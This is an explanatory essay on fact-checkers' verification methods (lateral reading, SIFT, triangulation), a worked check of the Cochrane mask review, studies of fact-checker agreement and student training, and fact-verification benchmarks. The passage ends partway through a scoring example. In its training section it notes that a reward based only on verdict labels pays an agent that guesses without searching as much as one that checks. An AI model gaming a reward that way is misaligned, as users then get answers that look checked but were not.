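# Teaching AI models the verification habits of professional fact-checkers

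## What fact-checkers do and how a model could learn it

Fact-checkers find out whether a statement is true and whether the evidence behind it is sound. Magazines and newspapers employ them to check articles before publication. Organisations such as FactCheck.org, a project of the Annenberg Public Policy Center in the United States, check what politicians, columnists and social-media users have already published. Many people now ask large language models, the type of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, whether a statement is true. These models write fluent answers, and many can search the web first, but that does not mean they search as a careful fact-checker would, or that training can make them do so.

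### The practices and where they come from

Wineburg and McGrew (2017), in *Lateral Reading*, introduced the terms *lateral reading* and *vertical reading* after watching professional fact-checkers, historians and students evaluate live websites. Lateral reading means judging a source by leaving it to find out what others say about it, usually in new browser tabs, while vertical reading relies on the source's own page, including its design, "About" text and references. Caulfield and Conlin, in *What "Reading Laterally" Means*, give two reasons to distrust vertical reading. An untrustworthy site's description of itself is probably untrustworthy too, and even a good site's description is as flattering as possible.

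*Click restraint*, also from Wineburg and McGrew, means looking over the search results before choosing which to open. The journalism institute Poynter (2023) advises readers to scan titles, snippets and dates first, because the top links are often advertisements or pages tuned to rank highly.

*Source triangulation* is the older practice of accepting a claim only when independent sources agree on it. Reporters do this when they look for a second source, and historians do it as part of source criticism. In *Attacks by Content*, Schlichtkrull (2025) summarises source criticism as choosing reliable sources, reading them reliably and combining them into a reliable narrative. Independence is hard to judge because ten web pages may all take a claim from one report, dataset or witness, their *evidence root*. A reader who counts those pages as independent support is misled by *false corroboration*.

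*Claim decomposition* means splitting a statement into smaller claims that can each be checked. Newsroom checkers do a version of it when they go through an article line by line. The term and the formal methods come largely from computer science, where each claim must make sense on its own before a program can search for it.

The best-known teaching version of these habits is SIFT, which Caulfield (2019), in *SIFT (The Four Moves)*, set out for students. The letters stand for four moves:

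- **Stop.** Before reading on, ask whether the source is a familiar one and what its reputation is. Stop again if the checking has wandered away from its purpose.
- **Investigate the source.** Take about a minute to learn who is behind the page and what their expertise and agenda are.
- **Find better coverage.** Leave the page and look for trusted reporting on the claim. If a "Save the Koalas Foundation" announces that koalas are extinct, the reader may do better to find the best source on koalas than to research the foundation.
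- **Trace** claims, quotes and media to their original context.

In a later essay, *SIFT for AI*, Caulfield credits Wineburg and McGrew's early findings as an influence and describes the principle as "doing before the thinking". Rival methods gave students long lists of questions to ponder, whereas SIFT gives them a few things to do. The difference also matters for AI models, because a program can detect whether a model searched for a publisher's name much more easily than whether it gave due thought to bias.

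### One article, checked

On 21 February 2023 the *New York Times* published an opinion column by Bret Stephens titled "The Mask Mandates Did Nothing. Will Any Lessons Be Learned?" Stephens drew on a new review of medical trials from Cochrane, a British non-profit known for such reviews, and on remarks by the review's lead author, Tom Jefferson.

Zhang's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Development and Evaluation of Assistive AI Systems for Assessing News Trustworthiness*, uses this article to show what a careful reader would ask. Zhang and colleagues wrote its ten sample questions to guide entrants in a public test of question-writing systems. Five concern who is speaking: whether Cochrane is reliable, whether Jefferson and the then head of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) count as experts on masks, and where Stephens and the journalist Maryanne Demasi stand politically. One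 concerns whether Cochrane published a study indicating that mask mandates do not work. The other four concern masks and pandemic policy: what evidence there is that masks protect, whether N95 respirators work better than surgical and cloth masks, what the CDC advises for schools, and whether China offers a good model of pandemic response. Entrants had to write questions that made sense without the article, kept to a single topic and could probably be answered from a single web page. The pieces produced by claim decomposition have to meet similar requirements.

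According to Zhang, a reader who looks up the answers would learn that Stephens is a conservative, that Jefferson had earlier published anti-mask articles that other scientists criticized, and that Demasi had been criticized for reports at odds with scientific consensus. This background is useful but doesn't settle anything about masks. The reader would also learn that commentators had misread the review, whose result was inconclusive.

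Decomposing "masks don't work" gives at least three claims: that a mask does not protect the person wearing it, that programmes encouraging people to wear masks do not slow the spread of disease, and that laws requiring masks do not slow it either. FactCheck.org's *What the Cochrane Review Says About Masks For COVID-19* (2023) separates these claims. The review covered 78 trials of physical measures such as hand-washing. Only about a dozen compared a mask programme with no programme, and only two of those took place during the pandemic. In the trial that carried the most weight, according to Cochrane's *Statement on 'Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread of respiratory viruses' review* (2023), 42.3% of the people in the mask group wore masks, against 13.3% in the comparison group. A programme can show little effect under those conditions even if masks protect their wearers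 well. The health researcher Julii Brainard also pointed out to FactCheck.org that mask-wearing in the trials was voluntary. The answer to the sample question about Cochrane is therefore that the study exists but did not test mandates.

Several sources can agree only because they all rely on the same one. Scientific American collected some of the headlines that followed the Cochrane review, among them "Masks Still Don't Work" and "12 Research Studies Prove Masks Didn't Work", all of which rested on that one review. The correction can mislead in the same way. FactCheck.org and Good Morning America both quote a statement by Karla Soares-Weiser, editor-in-chief of the Cochrane Library, that the results were inconclusive, so the two pages should count as one source. Good Morning America also describes the review as covering "masking programs, like mandates", a phrase that does not appear in Cochrane's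 statement and that blurs the point at issue. Tracing the quotation back to Cochrane removes the problem.

FactCheck.org went to the individual trials for more independent evidence. A trial in Bangladesh raised mask-wearing by nearly 30 percentage points and cut COVID-like illness by about 10%. A Danish trial found 18% fewer infections, but it was designed to detect a reduction of half or more, and the difference was not statistically significant. The trials are independent of each other and their results point in the same direction, but the outside experts interpreted them differently. Roger Chou, who studies medical evidence, thought masks probably lower an individual's risk by around 15%, while Brainard held that the evidence does not show prevention at the usual standard of 95% confidence. They agreed that the review does not show that masks "don't work". A checker should therefore mark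 "Cochrane showed that masks don't work" as refuted, but has good reason to be far more tentative in judging "masks don't work".

A check that stopped at Cochrane's 2023 statement about the review would miss its later decision. In March 2023 Cochrane said it wanted the review's summary reworded because readers could misinterpret it. In June 2024, after talking to the review's authors, it dropped the request because it had decided that the changes would not affect the scientific integrity of the content.

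### The automated pipeline

Computer scientists have worked on automating fact-checking for more than a decade, and most systems follow the same four steps. They choose a claim, ranking candidates by how much they merit checking and discarding those too vague to test. They then retrieve evidence, give a *verdict* (a label such as supported, refuted or not enough evidence), and explain the verdict to the user. Schlichtkrull reports that in a typical recent system, a language model writes search queries, a search engine returns pages, and a second call to the model works out what the pages imply. Researchers score such systems on *fact-verification benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of claims with reference verdicts and often reference evidence.

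This design omits much of what happened in the mask example. Source criticism has not traditionally been a component, as Schlichtkrull notes, although some researchers have proposed adding it. Without it, a system could retrieve four of those headlines, find that they agree and label the claim supported. There is also no standard stage for checking whether the retrieved pages rely on the same original evidence. Research systems also usually do not use existing fact-checks, because a new claim will not have any yet and using them looks like cheating. A human checker would look for one early on, and Schlichtkrull thinks AI systems in real use should too.

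Zhang makes the more basic objection that an article combines many claims and quotations with choices about framing, emphasis and omission, so a writer can mislead even when each sentence is accurate. In the thesis, Zhang therefore proposes systems that raise questions and gather background but leave the verdict to the reader. This avoids judgements that a sceptical reader may reject, though it requires more work from readers, who may have wanted an answer.

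### Where a habit can be put

The most relevant systems here are *search agents*, language models that issue search queries, read the results and decide when to stop and answer. At each step, the model can act like a fact-checker by surveying the list of results instead of opening the first one, or by looking for a second source instead of stopping at one page. Developers can improve these choices by changing the model's weights, instructions or workflow, or by adding a separate check of its answers.

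Training adjusts a model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. In fine-tuning on examples, developers collect worked fact-checks, written by people or by another model, and train the model further to produce similar text. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a score called the *reward*, and training adjusts the weights to make higher-scoring attempts more likely. If a claim has a reference verdict, a simple program can set the reward by comparing the model's verdict with it. There is no answer key for whether the model researched a publisher thoroughly enough, so for judgements like this developers can train a *reward model*, a second model that learns to score the first one's outputs, often from human ratings.

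Training of this kind strengthens whatever the reward measures. Suppose an attempt earns one point for the right label and nothing otherwise. If there are three equally common labels, an agent that guesses without opening any pages will be right a third of the time, and each lucky guess will earn as much as a correct label reached by tracing the claim to its source.

Instructions are much easier to change. In *SIFT Toolbox for Claude Released*, Caulfield published a prompt of about 12,000 characters that a user pastes into the chatbot Claude. It instructs the model to sort statements into tables of verified facts and errors, rate each source and give a verdict. If the user asks for "another round", the model should look for a source that conflicts with the majority view, one that supports it and one that gives a different answer. This covers much of triangulation, but the prompt doesn't instruct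 the model to check whether two agreeing sources took a claim from the same place. Caulfield reports running the prompt on nearly 1,000 inputs and checking every line of output for about 150 of them, but gives no scores, so the results are hard to compare with anything else.

A workflow goes further by fixing the order of steps in software. ReadProbe, an early system that Zhang helped build, has a language model write questions about a text, searches the web for each one, and then has the model write short answers that cite their sources. The model cannot skip the search because the software runs it every time.

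The remaining option is to check the model's output without changing the model. An *oversight protocol* is a fixed procedure for a person or another model to check an answer before anyone trusts or rewards it. Schlichtkrull tested how much ready-made checks help in 60 invented scenarios. In each, a search had returned a misleading document, and the model had to decide whether to include it in a summary. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 included the document in 90% of cases. The rate fell to 45% when the model was given a fact-check of the content, to 25% with a warning about the source, and to 6.7% with both. The source warning helped more than the fact-check in all 19 models tested, which is a good reason to add the source check that the standard pipeline leaves out. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and none of them had to find the warning themselves.

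### Ability, habit and a sound check

A *verification habit* is a checking procedure that a person or model carries out unprompted, such as looking into a source without a reminder. People often have the ability to use a warning that someone else supplies but lack the habit of checking for themselves. Check Please's *SIFT*, a short history of the method, notes that knowing about lateral reading does not automatically lead people to use it. *Moving Beyond Willpower* (2026), an article for academic librarians, argues that such strategies can work but depend on students' willpower to apply them.

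Models show a similar gap between what they can do and what they do unprompted. The programmer Simon Willison describes an example of Caulfield's in which Google's AI Mode, a search chatbot, usually handled a false claim about a photograph correctly but occasionally repeated it. When a follow-up asked for the evidence for and against, the chatbot began its answer without taking a side but ended by firmly concluding that the photograph was a fake. It could assess the claim, but the user had to ask. A test that tells a model to "verify this claim" will therefore miss the problem, since it measures only what the model does on request.

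If a company builds a checking prompt into its product as a standing instruction, users get the check without asking, so for them the product has the habit. The model underneath may not, and the behaviour can vanish when someone edits the prompt. Some tools fall in between. *Deep Background GPT Released* describes a shortened version of the toolbox that Caulfield packaged so that nobody needs to paste it in, but users still type commands to make it dig deeper.

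A correct verdict can also come from a poor check. A reader might learn that Stephens is a conservative and decide, on that basis alone, that he had misread the Cochrane review. The reader would be right, but the same method would give the wrong verdict on a conservative columnist who had read a study correctly. A good check can also lead to a wrong verdict, when a checker traces every claim and compares independent sources but the best available evidence later turns out to be wrong. Verdicts are easy to score because a program only has to compare labels. To score the check, an evaluator needs a record of what the model searched for, which pages it opened and what it took from them, and has to judge whether that was enough to support the answer.

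## Studies of expert fact-checkers and of people taught their methods

Most advice about reading the web like a fact-checker goes back to one small study. Wineburg and McGrew watched 45 people, one at a time, evaluate live websites for about 45 minutes each. Ten were fact-checkers at well-regarded news and political fact-checking organisations, ten were history professors, and 25 were first-year undergraduates at Stanford University. Participants could click, search and open tabs as they liked, and they thought aloud while software recorded the screen. The researchers expected all three groups to do well, because historians judge sources for a living and Stanford rejects 95% of its applicants.

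### Three tasks, three groups

The participants did six tasks, of which the paper reports three. In the first, they compared two articles on school bullying. One was from the American Academy of Pediatrics, the world's largest professional organisation of paediatricians, with 64,000 members. The other was from the American College of Pediatricians, a group of perhaps 200 to 500 members that broke away in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. The College's article looked scientific, with an abstract, references and a doctor's name on it, and it advised schools against treating any group of pupils as especially at risk. Participants had up to five minutes per site. All ten fact-checkers judged the Academy more reliable, while five of the historians equivocated and 15 of the 25 students chose the College.

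The second task was an article on minimumwage.com arguing that higher wages in Denmark had raised food prices and reduced the number of jobs. The site's "About" page names its parent as the Employment Policies Institute, which describes itself as a non-profit research organisation. Neither site discloses that Berman and Company, a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels, created both. Participants had five minutes, and those who had not reached the Institute by then got a hint and three more minutes.

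In the third task, participants read a news story about nine pupils who had sued California over teacher tenure, then tried to find out who had paid the legal bill of more than a million dollars. The answer was David Welch, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur.

| | Fact-checkers (10) | Historians (10) | Students (25) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean score on the College's site (out of 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
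| Mean score on the Academy's site (out of 2) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Mean score on the wage site, before the hint (out of 4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Number who traced the wage site to Berman | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Mean time to reach Berman, for those who did | 3 min 25 s | 6 min | 6 min 59 s |
| Mean score on the lawsuit (out of 4) | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Mean time to name the lawsuit's funder | 2 min 8 s | 2 min 1 s | 1 min 42 s |

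The fact-checkers left the College's page after 32 seconds on average, compared with 88 seconds for the historians who left and 100 for the students who left. Two historians and nine students never left. One fact-checker stayed eight seconds, searched for the organisation's name, read its Wikipedia entry and then went back to the article. He noticed the phrase about singling out no group, and said he would never have understood it from the article alone. Wineburg and McGrew call this first step of looking up the source "taking bearings".

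Leaving the page was not enough by itself. One historian searched for the wage site, but she typed its name as separate words without quotation marks and got a page of results published by the organisation she was investigating. She gave up and went back to reading the site's own research. A fact-checker on the same task skipped the first four search results because she recognised a better one below them, a directory of lobbying groups, and then followed its citation to a radio report to confirm what it said. She knew which sites were worth opening and how search engines order them. A person or a model could learn to open new tabs without gaining that knowledge.

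The lawsuit task is the most useful of the three for deciding how to score a check. The students were fastest. One of them found Welch's name in 34 seconds on a site run by a teachers' union that opposed the lawsuit, and accepted it without comment. A fact-checker took 50 seconds. She spent nearly 20 of them reading the search results before clicking, passed over the sites belonging to either side, found the name on Wikipedia and confirmed it in the *Washington Post*. Both gave the right answer, but Wineburg and McGrew's scale gave one point for a correct name from a questionable source and four for a name confirmed by a second source, provided at least one of the two was an established outlet.

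One historian went to the primary source, as historians learn to do, and never found Welch. He spent nearly three minutes in the original court filing, which does not mention Welch, so tracing the claim to its origin could not give him the answer.

### What 45 people can show

A sample this small can show that a method exists, and the recordings show in detail how it works, but the sample is much weaker evidence of how common the method is or how large its advantage is. Ten successes out of ten are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 69%. Ten fact-checkers and six historians reached Berman, a difference that chance could explain (p is about 0.09 on Fisher's exact test). Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the gap with the students on that outcome, or for the differences in average score on the first two tasks. For the lawsuit task, the paper reports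 a significant follow-up difference only between fact-checkers and students (p = .016). It also gives the same overall test statistic for this task as for the College's site, which looks like a copying error because the lawsuit scores are far closer together.

The researchers did not assign anyone to read laterally. The fact-checkers were younger than the historians, worked mostly in New York and Washington, and spent their days on this sort of material, and any of these differences might have helped them. Two of the ten historians worked much as the fact-checkers did, so the methods did not divide cleanly by profession. Wineburg and McGrew also acknowledge that other sites might have produced different results, since looking up the publisher helps most when the publisher is hiding something. The researchers chose the group deliberately, and Wineburg calls it "the opposite of a random sample"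 in Stanford University's *Stanford scholars observe 'experts' to see how they evaluate the credibility*.

The sharpest objection comes from Den Trumbull, who wrote the bullying article. In the American College of Pediatricians' *Commentary on a Stanford University Study* (2017), he argues that the fact-checkers were really "opinion checkers". He says they looked up what critics thought of the College, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Southern Poverty Law Center, and never tested the article's statements or references. Trumbull thinks the historians and students did the real checking, since they read the text.

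Wineburg and McGrew's task measured judgements about a publisher, and a disreputable publisher can print a true article. To find out whether anti-bullying programmes work better when they name particular groups, a reader would have had to look at the research, which neither the fact-checkers nor the historians did. Seven historians mentioned the article's references, but they were impressed that the references existed and carried the names of respectable journals. None of the comments that Wineburg and McGrew print describes opening a reference to see whether it supported the text. Four of the ten references were to an online dictionary, two Yahoo News blogs and a legal advocacy group. In the five minutes available, finding out who was behind the article was probably the most informative thing anyone could do.

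Trumbull also complained that the study had not gone through peer review. Wineburg and McGrew have since published a full version, *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise*, in the journal *Teachers College Record*.

### How newsrooms reach a verdict

Published verdicts take longer and involve more people than the triage a fact-checker does alone in five minutes with a browser. Lucas Graves, a media scholar who observed fact-checkers at work, divides the process into five parts: choosing a claim, contacting the person who made it, tracing where a false claim came from, dealing with experts, and showing the work (listed in Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2021, *Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction*). Search engines can help with most of these, but only the speaker can say what evidence a remark was supposed to rest on, and the answer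 may not be anywhere on the web.

Graves's article *Anatomy of a fact check* describes what fact-checkers do in practice, in response to the complaint that political argument is too full of values to check objectively. He argues that in unsettled cases, checkers rely on whether the facts cohere. Few political claims can be checked against a single decisive record, so a checker asks whether the documents, the experts and the speaker's own account fit together.

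Newsrooms differ over what counts as good evidence. *Some Observations on Fact-Checking Work with Implications for Computational Support* (2023) includes interviews with staff at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, who generally gather documents and compare the claim with them. One said that for a claim about a poverty statistic, they may just present the statistics and the caveats, and that they call an expert only for broader claims. At a mainstream news organisation, journalists talked to experts by default, because managers saw this as the way to protect a reputation for impartiality. The journalists kept track of whom to call for later checks, and had to watch for supposed experts who hid their positions.

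*Human and technological infrastructures of fact-checking* (Juneja and Mitra, 2022) reports that in-house checkers, who work on articles before publication, verify every line of a story, look for reputable primary sources (mostly through Google), and return the text to the journalist with a list of proposed changes. They check even lines that barely look like factual claims. One checker described a long debate with a colleague over a sentence saying that America is more divided today than ever. For opinions, they check whether the surrounding context is right.

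The last step is editorial review. According to *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), editors at PolitiFact, an American site that rates politicians' statements, each submit a rating and the majority decides. They also ask how the site has ruled before (its "jurisprudence"). At RMIT ABC Fact Check in Australia, a researcher and an expert fact-checker revise the draft until the fact-checker is satisfied, and then the whole team discusses the verdict. FactCheck.org publishes its conclusion without a graded label.

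This limits what a model can learn from published fact-checks. They present the evidence that fact-checkers kept, but usually leave out the dead ends and the rating that lost the vote. The published rating also depends partly on the organisation's past decisions, so an outsider with the same evidence could reasonably choose a neighbouring one.

### How often fact-checkers agree

If two professional organisations check the same claim and reach different verdicts, a model cannot match both. Their rate of agreement therefore limits how well a model can be expected to score against either one. Estimates of that rate range from about 64% to almost 100%, mostly because researchers defined agreement differently.

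Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, compared PolitiFact with the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker and found that both had checked only about one statement in ten. *FACTors* (Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues, 2025) reports that Lim's data covered 1,503 fact-checks from 2013 to 2016, and that the two outlets gave the same verdict on 49 (64%) of the 77 statements they had both checked. According to the abstract of an earlier draft, reprinted in *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017) on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, the agreement was a Cohen's κ (kappa) of 0.52, much lower than social scientists accept when two people code the same data.

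Cohen's κ corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here p₀ is the share of claims on which the two raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A κ of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters a lot because fact-checkers mostly check claims that turn out to be false. Suppose two checkers each label 90% of claims false and 10% true, at random. They will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). If they instead agree on 91% of claims, κ is only 0.5.

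Ordinary κ can also make two organisations look further apart than most readers would consider them. On a scale with five or six steps, it treats a disagreement between "false" and "mostly false" as just as serious as one between "false" and "true". Lim found that fact-checkers agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less on the ambiguous claims in between.

Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, worked on a larger scale and then read the disagreements. They used software to match claims between Snopes, which began by debunking internet rumours, and PolitiFact, from 2016 to 2022. Of 11,639 Snopes articles, 749 had a match. The two sites gave 521 of them (69.6%) the same rating, after the researchers had merged PolitiFact's "Pants on Fire" with "False". The other 228 broke down as follows:

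- In 98 cases, Snopes used a label that PolitiFact does not have, such as "Miscaptioned" or "Satire".
- In 59, the two sites stressed different things. Both found that members of Congress had not given themselves a 21% pay rise, but PolitiFact chose "Mostly False" because office budgets had gone up.
- In 57, the software had paired claims that were not really the same, such as "five people died" and "only one person died" in the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021.
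- In 13, Snopes had found a claim unproven and PolitiFact found it false.
- In one, the verdicts contradicted each other. It turned on whether the politician Ben Carson had meant illegal immigrants or anybody at all when he wrote that "anyone" involved in voter fraud should be deported and lose citizenship.

Lee and colleagues conclude that Snopes and PolitiFact largely agree, and on substance they seem to. But the paper's figure of "one contradiction in 749" comes from accounting for each of the other differences individually, whereas a benchmark that compares labels counts every difference as an error. Excluding the 57 false matches, the two sites gave identical labels to 521 of 692 claims, or 75%. So a model that matches PolitiFact's exact label about three-quarters of the time is doing roughly as well as Snopes would. A model that scored 95% would probably have learned PolitiFact's labeling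 conventions. If only outright contradictions count as errors, the ceiling is close to 100%.

*Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) found the same pattern in statements that Donald Trump made as president. For 109 statements that both the *Post* and PolitiFact had graded for severity, the grades correlated moderately, at 0.45. Trump's claim to have won awards for environmental protection got the *Post*'s worst ordinary rating, four Pinocchios, but PolitiFact rated it "Half True" because he had once received an award for donating land. The correlation is probably a little low because the *Post*'s database left out true and nearly true statements, and a narrow range of grades tends to weaken a correlation. Among the 64 statements that PolitiFact had rated true or mostly true, the researchers found one possible conflict over whether a statement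 was true or false. They also checked ten statements themselves without consulting any fact-checking site. All four researchers agreed on eight, and on the other two, one of them felt that the evidence was too ambiguous to call.

Altuncu and colleagues cite a count of 600 fact-checks by five Brazilian organisations during the 2022 presidential election, in which 142 checks overlapped and 97 of those (68%) had an agreed verdict. *Community Notes vs. Snoping* (2023) examined verdicts on social media posts, where the only choices were "misleading" and "not misleading". It found that verdicts from people who replied to a post with a professional fact-check agreed with the majority 97.9% of the time, compared with 83.1% for Community Notes, the corrections that ordinary users write on Twitter (now X).

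Fact-checking organisations also reach their verdicts less independently than their high agreement suggests. Fact-checkers read one another's work, as they should, so a second verdict is sometimes based partly on the first. Three days after Snopes rated a story about the rapper DMX and a COVID-19 vaccine unproven, PolitiFact rated it false and cited the Snopes article.

### Why the choice of claims matters

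All these figures come from the few claims that two organisations both chose to check. Altuncu and colleagues' dataset covers 39 organisations and 113,762 distinct claims in English, and their software found only 2,977 that more than one organisation had examined. They tuned the matching on a hand-labelled sample but did not check the full list by hand. The other 97% have no second professional opinion, so nobody knows how reliable those verdicts are in the sense that κ measures.

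A count of someone's false statements depends heavily on which organisation does the counting, because organisations have different aims when they choose what to check. The *Post* set out to catalogue all of Trump's false and misleading statements as president and listed 30,573. PolitiFact checked 938 statements, picking those that seemed newsworthy and likely to spread. Of the statements PolitiFact rated half true or worse, Markowitz and colleagues could not find 22.6% in the *Post*'s list, even though it was far longer. In a random sample of 100 PolitiFact checks, they found that Snopes had covered eight and FactCheck.org 21.

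Published fact-checks are a poor sample of what people say or ask about. Lee and colleagues found that only 11% of PolitiFact's articles, and 29% of Snopes's, rated a claim true or mostly true. A model that called everything false would score well on the PolitiFact set but be useless to someone with an ordinary question. Agreement among fact-checkers also varies by subject. Lee and colleagues describe earlier work in which fact-checkers agreed closely on American campaign advertisements from 2008 and 2012, and another study in which three fact-checkers agreed that climate change exists but disagreed about the consequences of the national debt.

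### Teaching the methods to students

Wineburg and McGrew could not tell whether lateral reading causes better judgements or is merely common among fact-checkers. Teaching it to people who do not already do it tests this more directly.

Brodsky and colleagues ran one of the better-controlled trials, in a first-year civics course at a large open-admission public university in the north-eastern United States. Four instructors each taught at least one class with lessons on lateral reading and at least one without. The lessons taught an earlier version of Caulfield's four moves, and Caulfield co-authored the paper. They took three class sessions, followed by three practice sessions and three homework assignments. 136 students had the lessons and 94 did not. Before and after the lessons, both groups judged how much to trust four pieces of online content, some sound and some not, and explained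 why.

The researchers marked each answer from 0 to 4. A student who searched elsewhere but misjudged the content got a 3, and one who searched and judged it correctly got a 4. Before the lessons, 7% of students earned a 4 on at least one problem. Afterwards, 61% of the taught students did. On average, the taught students earned a 4 on 1.07 of the four problems, against 0.03 for the comparison group, so they still failed to search and judge correctly on nearly three of the four. The share of taught students who earned a 4 ranged from 14% on tracing a source to 44% on suspect news stories.

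These results call for some caution because whole classes, rather than individual students, either had the lessons or didn't. The marks also depended on what students wrote about their reasoning, and a student who had just spent six sessions on lateral reading would know to mention a search. A student in the comparison group who searched without saying so would have lost marks.

Asking students directly would have been worse, because finding out whether someone has a verification habit requires watching what they do. Before the lessons, both groups reported that they "sometimes" or "often" checked information against other sources when looking things up for school, but almost none of them did so in the test. Among the taught students, those who went on to earn a 4 had not reported more lateral reading than those who never earned one.

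In *Lateral reading: College students learn to critically evaluate internet sources*, Breakstone, Smith and colleagues (2021) added four one-hour lessons to an online nutrition course. The lessons used examples about food, and the test used social and political ones, so an improvement would show at least some transfer to a new subject. The 87 students' average score rose from 3.95 to 7.08 out of 13. Different course sections took the two versions of the test in opposite orders, so an easier second test can't be the whole explanation. But because there was no comparison group, practice or other learning that summer could explain the gain.

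The most informative question was about a website that disputed the scientific consensus on climate change. The instructions told students that they could open a new tab and search. Before the lessons, 3 of the 87 students did so. Afterwards 67 did, a very large change in behaviour, but only 36 of those 67 correctly questioned the site's credibility. The other 31 either decided that the site was credible or rejected it for an irrelevant reason.

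It seems easier to stop people using poor signals of trustworthiness than to get them to recognise good ones. After the lessons, the number of students who thought that a ".org" address made a site trustworthy fell from 23 to 7, and the number who judged sites by appearance fell from 14 to 4.

Neither trial establishes how long the effect lasts. Brodsky and colleagues gave their final test in week 10 of the term, and the classes were still practising in week 8. The trials also don't establish whether students check things when they aren't being tested, which they would need to do for lateral reading to be fully a habit.

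*Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial in the high schools of an urban district, where regular teachers taught the method in six 50-minute lessons during a required government course. Among 499 students, those who had the lessons improved more at judging online content than those in matched classes without them. The method therefore worked when regular teachers taught it, although the classes were again matched rather than randomised.

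*Lateral reading and monetary incentives to spot disinformation about science* (Panizza, Ronzani and colleagues, 2022) reports two online experiments that tested the effects of instruction and payment, separately and together. The 5,387 participants saw posts in a simulated social-media feed and judged whether the content was scientifically valid. Some got a pop-up recommending lateral reading and click restraint, and some could earn money for correct answers. Both the pop-up and the payment increased the use of fact-checking techniques. Payment improved accuracy overall, the pop-up improved it only when the source was unfamiliar, and the two together did more than either alone. The effect of payment suggests that many people can check better than they usually bother to. The pop-up's narrower effect may be because looking up a publisher adds little when the reader already knows it.

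### When searching makes people believe false stories

*Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase Its Perceived Veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2024) found that searching online to evaluate false news articles made people more likely to believe them. In five experiments, people judged whether news articles, some of them false, were true, and some participants were encouraged to search online first. The advice to leave the page and search assumes that the search will turn up something better than the page, but in these experiments it often didn't.

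To find out why, the researchers used a browser extension that recorded participants' searches and the results they received. The effect was concentrated among people whose results contained low-quality sources. A false story that has just appeared may have no fact-check yet and little coverage by reliable outlets, while several unreliable sites have already repeated it. Researchers call this gap a *data void*. People who paste the headline into a search box are especially likely to encounter one, because the distinctive words of a false headline occur mainly on sites spreading it. The search then returns several sites that seem to corroborate the story but are only repeating it. This evidence is weaker than the main result because the experimenters controlled who searched but not who got bad results, and people who write poor queries may also be easier to persuade.

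The experiments contradict the classroom trials less directly than they might seem to, because Aslett and colleagues told people to search but did not teach them what to search for or which results to trust. Most participants had no reason to look up the publisher and skip results from the publisher's own network, as the fact-checkers did on the wage site. The 31 nutrition students who left the climate site and still misjudged it showed a milder form of the same problem.

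Searching also raised belief in *true* stories from low-quality outlets, so it made people more likely to believe what they had read, whether or not it was right, rather than simply worse at telling true from false. A training scheme that rewarded people or models for the number of searches they ran could easily produce the same result.

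## Benchmarks that compare a model's verdicts with fact-checkers' verdicts

Researchers mostly test automated fact-checkers on fact-verification benchmarks. A score means little unless the benchmark prevents shortcuts, such as copying the verdict from a published fact-check.

### From FEVER to AVeriTeC

The best-known early benchmark is FEVER, which James Thorne and colleagues released in 2018. Annotators wrote more than 185,000 claims from Wikipedia sentences, altering true claims to make false ones. A system earned credit for a verdict only if it also found the right evidence in Wikipedia. However, nobody had made these claims in public life. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) also notes that models trained on FEVER often react to how a claim is worded.

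Other researchers took real claims from fact-checking sites. In one such collection, MultiFC, the evidence often came from the same article that gave the verdict, so a model could copy the answer.

Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023), in *AVeriTeC*, tried to avoid both faults. Their benchmark has 4,568 real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations. Paid annotators, who were not journalists, built each entry in stages:

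- One annotator took the claim from a published fact-check and added missing context. "We have 21 million unemployed", for example, cannot be checked until someone says which country and when.
- Another read the fact-check and rebuilt its reasoning as questions, answered them from web pages, and gave a verdict. The fact-check itself could not serve as evidence, and a search tool showed only pages dated before the claim.
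- A third saw only the claim, the questions and the answers, and gave a verdict independently. If the two verdicts differed, new annotators repeated the last two steps, and the researchers dropped the claim if they still disagreed.

The four possible verdicts are "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence", and "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". The last covers claims on which sources disagree and claims that are true but leave out something important. For example, a politician said in 2020 that the United States had cut greenhouse emissions in previous years. The annotators found that emissions fell from 7,371 million tonnes in 2007 to 6,472 million in 2017, but that carbon dioxide emissions rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018. They labelled the claim cherry-picking.

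### How the score works

AVeriTeC gives no credit for a verdict unless the evidence resembles the annotators' evidence closely enough. In the original version, a program compares each question-and-answer pair that the system submits with each reference pair, using METEOR, a measure of word overlap between 0 and 1. It then matches submitted pairs to reference pairs, one to one, in whatever way gives the highest total:

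u = (1/n) × max Σ f(a, r)

Here n is the number of reference pairs, f(a, r) is the METEOR similarity between a submitted pair a and its matched reference pair r, and the maximum is over all possible matchings. Only the first ten submitted pairs count. A claim scores 1 if its verdict is correct and u is at least 0.25, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a claim has three reference pairs and a system submits three pairs with these similarities:

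| | Reference 1 | Reference 2 | Reference 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Submitted A | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Submitted B | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Submitted C | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

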